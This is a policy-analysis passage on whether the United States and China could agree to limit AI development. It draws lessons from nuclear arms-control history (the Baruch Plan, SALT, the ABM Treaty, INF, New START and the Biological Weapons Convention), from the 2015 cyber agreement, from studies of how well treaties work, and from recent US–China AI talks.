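U is how much a state values an agreement, V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the difference between the two gains. A state with a k of 0 cares only about its own gain.

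Suppose a freeze on AI development would be worth 4 to the United States, which would keep its lead, and 2 to China, which would be safer but stay behind. Both would do better than in a race, which is worth 0 to each. But if each country subtracts k for every point by which its rival gains more, China values the freeze at 2 − 2k and refuses it if k is above 1. A shared ceiling that let China catch up might be worth 5 to China and 2 to the United States. The United States would then value the ceiling at 2 − 3k and refuse it if k were above two-thirds.

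An added concession can make such a deal acceptable. If the United States could transfer one point to China along with the freeze, each would gain 3 and k would no longer matter.

The size of k depends on what the rival could do with its gains. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states worry about relative gains when the expected losses from war are low enough that a stronger rival might attack. The same year, Duncan Snidal showed that the worry is greatest when there are only two states, because in a larger group a state that loses ground to one partner may gain on others. Both arguments are discouraging for AI, because its development is close to a two-country contest and might give the winner a military advantage.

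Nuclear weapons may have been easier to negotiate over than AI. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more bombs. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would likewise stop being useful.

### The order of concessions in the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed giving an international authority control of all dangerous atomic work. Under the terms in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would give up its bombs only after inspections and penalties were in place.

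| Step | What the Soviet Union would give up | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of the world's uranium and thorium | Secrets about its deposits | Nothing comparable |
| Inspections and international management | Secrecy about its territory and its bomb programme | Some control of its atomic plants, in stages |
| Penalties that no country could veto | Its main protection in a United Nations full of American allies | Its own veto, which it needed less |
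| Disarmament, once the controls worked | The chance to build a bomb | Its bombs, their production and the knowledge of how to make them |

Washington would therefore have learned Soviet secrets while it still had its bombs, and could then have withdrawn. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He said the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, information about their uranium and the state of their research, and Baruch wanted both before the United States decided whether to continue.

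Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed nearly the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, would oversee compliance, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm before it could be confident that nobody else was building a bomb. It was also bringing its troops home, and according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, it would not give up its atomic deterrent in Europe without adequate controls.

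Some proposals would have shared the risk more evenly. A State Department plan from December 1945 would have let later stages begin before earlier ones had finished. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which Baruch adapted, would have spread atomic plants among several countries so that no country had a decisive advantage if the system collapsed. Baruch kept that idea but put much of his effort into abolishing the veto. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, since a serious violation would wreck the treaty anyway and leave the other parties free to go to war.

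Moscow did move a little on inspections. Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, though these bodies would have been part of the Security Council system. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the proposals' adoption.

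The order of steps in Baruch's plan gave Moscow good reason to refuse, but a fairer order would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. American officials also overestimated their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to catch up soon, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to offer much for an agreement.

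### What made SALT I acceptable

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear strength but very different forces. The SALT I talks produced the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which satellites could monitor. FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the numbers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
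| Submarine missile launchers in the initial limits | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |
| Missile-defence sites allowed | 2 | 2 |

The Soviet Union could have 2,358 missile launchers and the United States 1,710, and replacing old launchers did not change either total. The United States accepted 38% more Soviet launchers partly because the agreement left out bombers and missiles with several warheads, and the United States was ahead in both. It had also not added a missile launcher since 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year. The United States therefore gave up little by agreeing to a freeze, which stopped a Soviet build-up that worried it.

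The limits on missile defence helped the Soviet Union in a similar way, because American technology was better. The talks had long been deadlocked because Moscow wanted to limit only defences, while Washington insisted on limiting offensive weapons as well. In May 1971 the two sides agreed to work towards a permanent treaty on defences and some limits on offence, with more talks to follow. The unequal missile limits would last only five years, which made them easier to accept.

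Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, calls the omission of multiple warheads one of the most glaring lapses in the history of arms control, because each side could add a great many warheads without building another launcher. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry on the *SALT Treaties*, the Interim Agreement, unlike the ABM Treaty, was not significant as arms control. The two governments had found terms they could accept partly by not limiting what they most wanted to keep. A limit on the size of AI training runs might be acceptable for the same reason if it let both countries continue research into better algorithms.

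### Different reasons to support one treaty

The ABM Treaty also had to satisfy Americans who disagreed about what arms control was for. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, sorts them by what they think causes war:

- **Disarmament.** Arms makers and a militaristic culture cause war, so countries should have fewer weapons.
- **Stability.** Weapons that reward striking first cause war, so countries should limit those weapons.
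- **Advantage.** Aggressive states cause war, so arms control should keep them weaker than peaceful ones.

President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, belonged to the advantage camp. In 1969 he wanted twelve missile-defence sites. He and his deputy, David Packard, believed American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet one. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency thought missile defences were destabilising and wanted to stop building them.

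Congress brought the two groups together. That August the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of the system, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get their twelve sites soon, so they began to favour limiting the Soviets to the same small number that Congress would fund. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed very low limits, and the Soviets immediately accepted them in principle.

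Laird and Packard regretted this when Congress seemed willing to fund more sites. They pushed for a four-to-one American advantage, and later for thousands of American interceptors while the Soviets kept a single site. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept only equality. The advantage camp still got permission to test, freedom to research more exotic defences, and a clause that let either side leave. That camp could see the treaty as a way to hold back the Soviets until American technology improved. The stability camp got its limits immediately.

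Supporters of disarmament adopted the treaty in the 1980s as a basis for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. By the late 1990s, many in the advantage camp thought missile defences were ready for serious testing and deployment. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw. Maurer concludes that the treaty lasted as long as it served enough different purposes.

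Maurer's evidence comes mostly from the American side, and a single treaty can't show how often such coalitions work. But the treaty is a counterexample to the view that an agreement needs everyone to want the same thing. An AI limit might attract some Americans who fear losing control of AI and others who want to hold China back. But Beijing can hear these arguments too, and a senator who promises that a deal will preserve America's lead gives China a reason to reject it.

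An agreement can still give each country a different advantage. Maurer points out that Japan accepted a limit of six-tenths of the American battleship tonnage in 1922, but the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Japan had the stronger position close to home despite its smaller fleet.

### Why China refuses nuclear limits

China has mostly taken the follower's position in nuclear talks. The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) summarises China's long-held view that its arsenal is too far behind the American and Russian ones to belong in the negotiations. In October 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called it unfair to expect China to join on the same terms. The Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az reported her remarks alongside January estimates from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI of about 620 warheads for China, 5,042 for the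 United States and 5,420 for Russia.

China is catching up in nuclear weapons. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, cites a Pentagon estimate that China is likely to have more than 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. Feng thinks Beijing uses the promise of talks to win concessions without intending to change its plans.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, a small sign of movement. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the two larger powers must first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. That would leave the United States with about 3,000, still nearly five times China's total.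 If Trump described the offer accurately, China might settle for less than equality, though only in return for a cut that he called "a hard thing".

China has also accepted some rules that left it behind the United States. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after 45 tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000. The treaty imposed the same rule on everyone, with no unequal numerical limits that would have put China's inferiority in writing. But neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and Washington now accuses China of testing again.

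This suggests that Beijing would resist an AI agreement that assigned it a smaller share of the world's compute, but might consider a ban that applied equally to both countries. Waiting for parity, as the Soviet Union did between 1964 and 1972, could take too long if AI keeps advancing at its current speed.

Chinese officials have another reason to distrust Cold War comparisons. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, recalls in his Townhall article reminding someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to start working together on nuclear risks. The person replied that this "did not end well" for Moscow.

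### How large the AI gap is

The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI depends on whether one measures models or chips. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Such comparisons leave out models that labs have not released. Distillation may also help a Chinese developer catch up without giving it the ability to take the lead.

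The difference in chips is much larger. The Economist estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute, close to its eight-to-one lead in warheads. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expected the ratio to reach seventeen by 2027. McGuire supports export controls, and his forecast assumes Huawei will keep to its published plans.

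Different limits would therefore have very different effects on the American lead.

| Limit | Likely effect on the American lead | Who has more reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Each country keeps its current compute | The United States keeps about seven times as much | China |
| Both have the same ceiling on total compute | The lead shrinks as China builds up to the ceiling | The United States |
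| Both have the same ceiling on model capability | The lead could disappear within months if the ceiling is near today's frontier | The United States |
| Neither lets AI improve itself without supervision | The lead remains for now, but neither side can use self-improvement to pull ahead | Whichever expects to get there first |

The last limit comes closest to a rule that applies equally to both sides without requiring them to have equal forces, but it is also one of the hardest to check. A limit on compute would be easier to monitor, but the United States and China would have to bargain over the numbers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in SALT I.

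### Chips as payment

Since China wants access to American technology, Washington could in theory relax its export controls in exchange for safety commitments. People call this "chips for safety".

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) thinks the two countries can now have a better conversation about AI than they did in Geneva in 2024. In his account, the American delegation to those talks brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. He thinks China has since begun to take those risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for them. He proposes that the two sides compare methods of testing models, without revealing the prompts or specialised data that could help someone misuse AI.

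If Singer is right that both countries already want protection from the same dangers, Washington shouldn't have to offer China concessions to get it to discuss them. That reasoning works well for exchanging test methods, which requires little sacrifice, but less well for a limit that would keep China behind, because the two countries can fear the same accidents and still disagree about who should bear the burden of preventing them.

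Chips would also be awkward to trade for safety promises, because China would keep the chips even if it abandoned its promises the next day. Washington could reduce this risk by selling chips in instalments or by renting out access to American data centres, since it could halt either one. But Beijing would then depend on a supplier that had already used such dependence against it.

Beall agrees that the United States should not trade away its controls, but he puts more faith in pressure. He says the Geneva talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage, and that it has some now. As evidence, he says the people he met in China all complained about export controls, limits on renting foreign compute, and blacklists, then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. He wants Washington to keep tightening the controls.

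His claim about 2024 is doubtful. The main American controls on AI chips dated from October 2022, and Singer says the Chinese delegation wanted them removed. Washington had leverage but did not want to trade it away. Beall doesn't either, so it is unclear what China would gain by making concessions. A threat of further controls works only if Beijing believes that cooperation would prevent them, and Beall says Washington should tighten controls anyway.

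Beijing has consistently treated the controls as an attempt to hold China back. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. In Geneva the following year, its delegation formally objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. If China is asked to accept safety limits while the controls tighten, Beijing may therefore see the limits as a second attempt to hold it back.

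China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips complicates the bargain further. If Beijing prefers to build its own industry, American chips may be worth less to it than its complaints suggest. Chipmaking machines would help it become independent, but for the same reason Washington would be even less willing to sell them.

### Getting the terms past domestic critics

A government also needs support at home, and the terms that win it can drive the other side away. Truman chose Baruch in 1946 largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Baruch then made the American proposal tougher and less acceptable to Moscow. Political scientists call this a two-level game because leaders must strike one bargain abroad and another at home.

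SALT II shows how demanding the second bargain can be. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty in August 1972 by 88 votes to 2, but many members disliked that the Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles. Congress approved that agreement with an amendment from Senator Henry Jackson urging that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. When the SALT II talks began that November, equal numbers were one of the main American aims, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (2021). Two years later, President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers.

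The treaty that President Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 set equal totals but let the Soviet Union keep 308 launchers for very large missiles, a type the United States did not have. Critics such as Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, warned that these missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty by only 9 votes to 6, and the full Senate needed a two-thirds majority to approve it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never held it.

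The invasion makes it impossible to know whether the Senate would have rejected the terms. Both governments mostly observed the limits until 1986, so an unratified agreement can have some effect. A president could avoid the Senate by making an AI deal a political commitment, but a successor could drop it just as easily. Wolfsthal, who advised President Obama on arms control, thinks American politics has become too polarised to sustain support for treaties from one administration to the next. He also finds little evidence that arms control affects elections, which gives a president some freedom to pursue a deal.

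Xi does not need the approval of an independent legislature. But Chinese officials and companies have spent years preparing for American restrictions, and he would still have to persuade them that a new limit was not another of those restrictions.

Public opinion may not be the main obstacle in the United States. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. They might still reject a deal that let China catch up. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. That enthusiasm might make a pause less popular in China, but the Chinese respondents were more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population, and the question was about products,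 not an agreement with Washington.

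## What happens when a party cheats or leaves

No court can force the United States or China to keep a promise. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states consent, and either country can veto action by the UN Security Council. The parties to an agreement therefore have to punish violations themselves, and Dodge and Hochberg argue that the parties usually lack the will to do so.

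### What a victim can do

The bluntest responses to cheating are to leave the agreement or to stay in it and match the violation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of such retaliation kept both sides restrained. But punishment also hurts the victim. In that game, the victim would score 1 per round by racing and 3 if it could persuade the cheater to return to the deal, so it has a reason to forgive. Leaving is also a crude response to a small violation, and Egel and Vaynman point out that the two sides would then have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty from the beginning.

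Sanctions can punish a violator without ending the agreement. The Security Council sanctioned Iran over its nuclear programme while every country, including Iran, stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The 2015 nuclear deal lifted those sanctions but included a "snapback" rule. If a party complained that Iran was cheating, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that vote would therefore restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and Russia and China could not prevent it. A similar rule might repair the draft AI treaty described above, which lets Washington and Beijing each block a finding against itself. But UN sanctions on either country would be far harder to enforce than sanctions on Iran.

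The snapback also protected only one side. The United States left the deal in 2018 although Iran was complying, and Iran could respond only by breaking the limits. In *No Losers*, Perkovich contrasts Russia, which has tended to cheat on arms agreements, with the United States, which has tended to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating may be less risky for states without opposition parties or a free press. Chinese negotiators may worry more about American withdrawal, since a president can announce it at any time.

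A victim can also wait, and withhold something the violator wants until it complies. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The United States stayed in the treaty, though many Americans wanted to leave it or refuse to negotiate until the Soviets complied. It signed the INF Treaty in 1987 and made removal of the radar a condition of a further treaty on long-range weapons. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The United States could tolerate a six-year wait because a single radar was unlikely to decide the Cold War.

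### The treaty without inspectors

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that arms control works between enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

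The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Estimates for the whole programme, including military laboratories and other ministries, run to about 60,000. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant bacteria. According to Alibek, one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise.

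The first strong public sign came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The American government suspected the truth but could not prove it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, the same year Alibek left for the West. Russia has never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

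Even after Pasechnik's defection, the Soviet Union faced few consequences for the violation. The American and British governments confronted Moscow privately in 1990, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev or endanger other agreements. Nobody imposed sanctions. An American threat to restart its own program would also have been weak, since the United States had given up biological weapons because it saw little military use for them. The threat to resume would be stronger under an AI agreement, because American and Chinese companies would be eager to restart whatever they had stopped.

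Like Biopreparat, secret AI research can take place in ordinary-looking buildings under commercial cover, with much of the important knowledge held in the heads of the staff. Outsiders might first notice it because of an accident. Biopreparat also weakens Scher's hope that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could expose a secret project. Its staff was comparable in size to the pool of people Scher thinks can do frontier AI research, yet no one as senior as Pasechnik defected for about 15 years. Chinese researchers travel and publish much more freely than Soviet ones did, though a government could restrict those it recruited for secret work.

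Training a frontier model is easier to detect than growing bacteria, so the comparison is closest for small experiments and models that need few chips. The biological convention is also weak evidence about agreements with inspections, since it had none. Alibek had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme. Inspections in the 1970s might have exposed the Soviet violation and removed one of the Soviet excuses for it.

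### How INF and New START ended

The INF Treaty had achieved most of its purpose long before it collapsed in 2019. By June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Those missiles could reach Moscow or Western European capitals within minutes, so leaders had little time to check a warning and might have launched first by mistake. Wolfsthal counts the extra time to decide as one of the treaty's main benefits.

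In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, at ranges banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. INF inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side had a routine way to settle the dispute. The United States raised the matter in meetings and penalised Russian companies. It gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. Within three weeks it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

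Dodge and Hochberg could fairly cite this as a case of cheating that five years of diplomacy failed to stop. But the treaty had also become less attractive to both parties, because China and other countries were free to build the missiles that Russia and the United States had given up. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have come to see the balance as unfair, and argues that agreements need adjusting when this happens because the side that feels disadvantaged will look for a way to escape them. Russia could have withdrawn legally. Wolfsthal notes that the United States at least gave Moscow advance warning when it left the ABM Treaty, and he blames much of today's distrust on Russia's choice to violate agreements instead of leaving them. He recommends much longer notice periods for future treaties.

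New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Both had met the treaty's limits by 2018. By early 2023, their inspectors had made 328 visits, and the two governments had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would still respect the limits. The United States responded in kind by withholding its own data and cancelling Russian inspectors' visas, but Russia did not resume participation.

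New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. Trump said he wanted a wider agreement that included China.

New START's inspections stopped because of a war, and its limits ended when the treaty expired as scheduled. It still capped the two largest nuclear arsenals for 15 years, and INF kept a class of missiles out of Europe for most of its 31 years. An AI agreement that lasted 15 years would probably be a major success. But when the nuclear treaties ended, each side could still retaliate against any attack, whereas the end of an AI agreement could set off the short race to superintelligence that Kokotajlo described.

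### The 2015 promise on hacking

The closest precedent between Washington and Beijing is the agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, both governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Spying for national security could continue. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to meet twice a year to review those responses. The agreement included no inspections and listed no penalties.

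The best public measurements come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). The American security company studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, it identified 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them in the United States. Segal reports in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the number of compromised networks fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

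The agreement cannot have caused all of that decline, because most of it came first. It began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye and Segal give several possible reasons:

- **American pressure.** In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. Shortly before Xi's visit it also let it be known that it was preparing sanctions.
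- **Changes in China.** Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain.
- **Better hiding.** Chinese groups may have become more skilled, so that FireEye saw fewer of their intrusions.
- **Other targets.** Another security company, Kaspersky, reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation firms nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

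Some evidence suggests that the promise itself mattered. An article on the legal website Lawfare describes an internal FireEye study of Western companies doing genetic research, a field Beijing considered a priority. Chinese hackers had targeted these companies before the agreement, and the study found that this targeting decreased dramatically afterwards. But Chinese hacking was already declining overall, so the decrease could be a late part of the same trend.

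Violations were also hard to define. Thirteen of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan in the nine months after the deal. Some of them looked at navigation technology, which both air forces and manufacturers can use. FireEye could not tell whether such a theft was forbidden without knowing who used the data. Inspectors would face a similar problem under a ban on some military uses of AI.

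By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. That spring the trade office concluded, in a report that prepared the way for tariffs, that China was still hacking American firms for commercial secrets, according to Asia Times. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the deal, though he added that attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. China denied the accusation. The following month American prosecutors charged more Chinese hackers and cited the 2015 promise.

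In 2024 the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative said the tariffs had encouraged China to drop some of its practices for acquiring foreign technology, but that it had become more aggressive in others, especially hacking. The office had imposed the tariffs, so it had an interest in finding both that they worked and that they were still needed.

Kimmel is right that the promise was short-lived, but "unenforceable" is too strong if the indictments and the threat of sanctions helped to reduce the hacking for a few years. Beijing could meet Washington's specific demand without giving up other spying, and Xi's own reforms also favored less hacking, whereas a limit on AI development would require much larger concessions.

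### Do treaties change what states do?

Individual cases can't show how often treaties work. Researchers have tried to estimate this statistically, but countries choose which treaties to join, and many join those they already intend to keep.

A treaty can look very successful without changing what any country does. Suppose that 80 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 are determined to build them. If 70 of the first group and 5 of the second sign a treaty, and every country acts as it would have anyway, about 7% of members (5 of 75) will build a bomb, compared with 60% of non-members (15 of 25).

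Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a study of the NPT. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. In any year, a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14% for a member.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington research centre CSIS, calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far to whether the treaty reduces proliferation, but doubts that the question can be settled. Governments hide their interest in the bomb, so two countries that look alike in the data may have very different plans. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse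 their result. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The treaty did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. As the former State Department official Christopher Ford recounts, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 after inspectors caught it hiding work on plutonium, suspended that decision, and left for good in 2003. It has since tested nuclear weapons several times, but no other country has left the treaty. Membership may also affect how other countries respond to a violation. In a conference paper, Kaplow (2015) found that a state's record of joining nuclear agreements helped predict whether others would take costly action if it sought nuclear weapons.

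The widest review is much less encouraging. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies, which covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. When they put the results on a common statistical scale, they found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no measurable benefit overall.

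In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman say that enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. A human rights treaty that asks governments to report on themselves has little in common with one that sends inspectors to missile factories, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict what arms controllers believe about monitoring.

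The review also covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out SALT, INF and New START, the most relevant cases. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously. They also found smaller effects for treaties negotiated in larger groups, which slightly favours a deal that starts with Washington and Beijing.

The finding about enforcement is also hard to interpret because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to obey. In a related argument, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom wrote in 1996 that countries keep most treaties because most treaties ask for little, and that agreements requiring real sacrifice need stronger punishments. If they are right, compliance with easy agreements is a poor guide to whether countries would comply with a limit on frontier AI.

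### Penalties that members want to apply

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of enforcement built into a treaty. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. As more countries joined, the market left for the others shrank. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a country that might have preferred to let others make the sacrifice now did better by joining, provided that enough others had joined, as in a stag hunt. The penalty was also credible, because members' own companies benefited when competitors lost access to their market.

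Poorer countries got an extra ten years and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991. The world has since eliminated about 98% of the chemicals. The trade measures were only part of the reason, because chemical companies were finding substitutes and the ban was worthwhile for rich countries whatever other countries did.

The protocol also offers a rare example of outsiders catching a violation in China and seeing it stop. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. A second team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government sent inspectors to factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply without any country imposing sanctions. The case suggests that Beijing will sometimes act on outside evidence when the activity matters little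 to it. The offenders were apparently private manufacturers of insulating foam, and Beijing might not respond the same way if foreigners exposed a secret state AI project.

An AI agreement could copy the trade measures by letting only members buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. That might persuade many other countries to join, but it would put less pressure on China, because the United States and its allies already refuse to sell it their best chips and chipmaking machines. Washington would have to relax some of these controls before it could threaten to restore them. China can put similar pressure on the United States by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, as it did in 2025.

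## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

Between May 2024 and early December 2026, the United States and China held a few rounds of talks on AI, made one statement about nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a warning line. The US Treasury secretary also describes a promise about military AI, but it is not in China's official account of the meeting. The two countries have signed no treaty on AI and have set no penalties for breaking what they agreed.

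### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. Chinese agencies for science, industry, economic planning and the internet attended in support.

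The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as specialised work on risk and national security. The climate comparison is not reassuring, because Beijing suspended those talks in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives.

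The delegations in Geneva issued no joint statement and did not commit to anything, including a second round of talks. Accounts differ on what they discussed. MacCarthy and Schonander think the meeting focused on military uses of AI, Fudan University mentions risks and global governance, and Singer remembers that the Americans came to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese officials wanted export controls lifted.

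In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting. In its paper on how to organise the 2026 talks, Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still interpret radar data or recommend targets, and a president who launched a strike because of its false warning would not have broken the promise. The United States had already adopted a similar rule in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so the statement required no change in American practice, but it did put China's commitment on record.

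The official Geneva talks and Center's post at the State Department both ended after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Asia Society. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* notes that little cooperation followed the nuclear statement until May 2026.

### The talks resume

Trump and Xi agreed to open a new government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no date or agenda.

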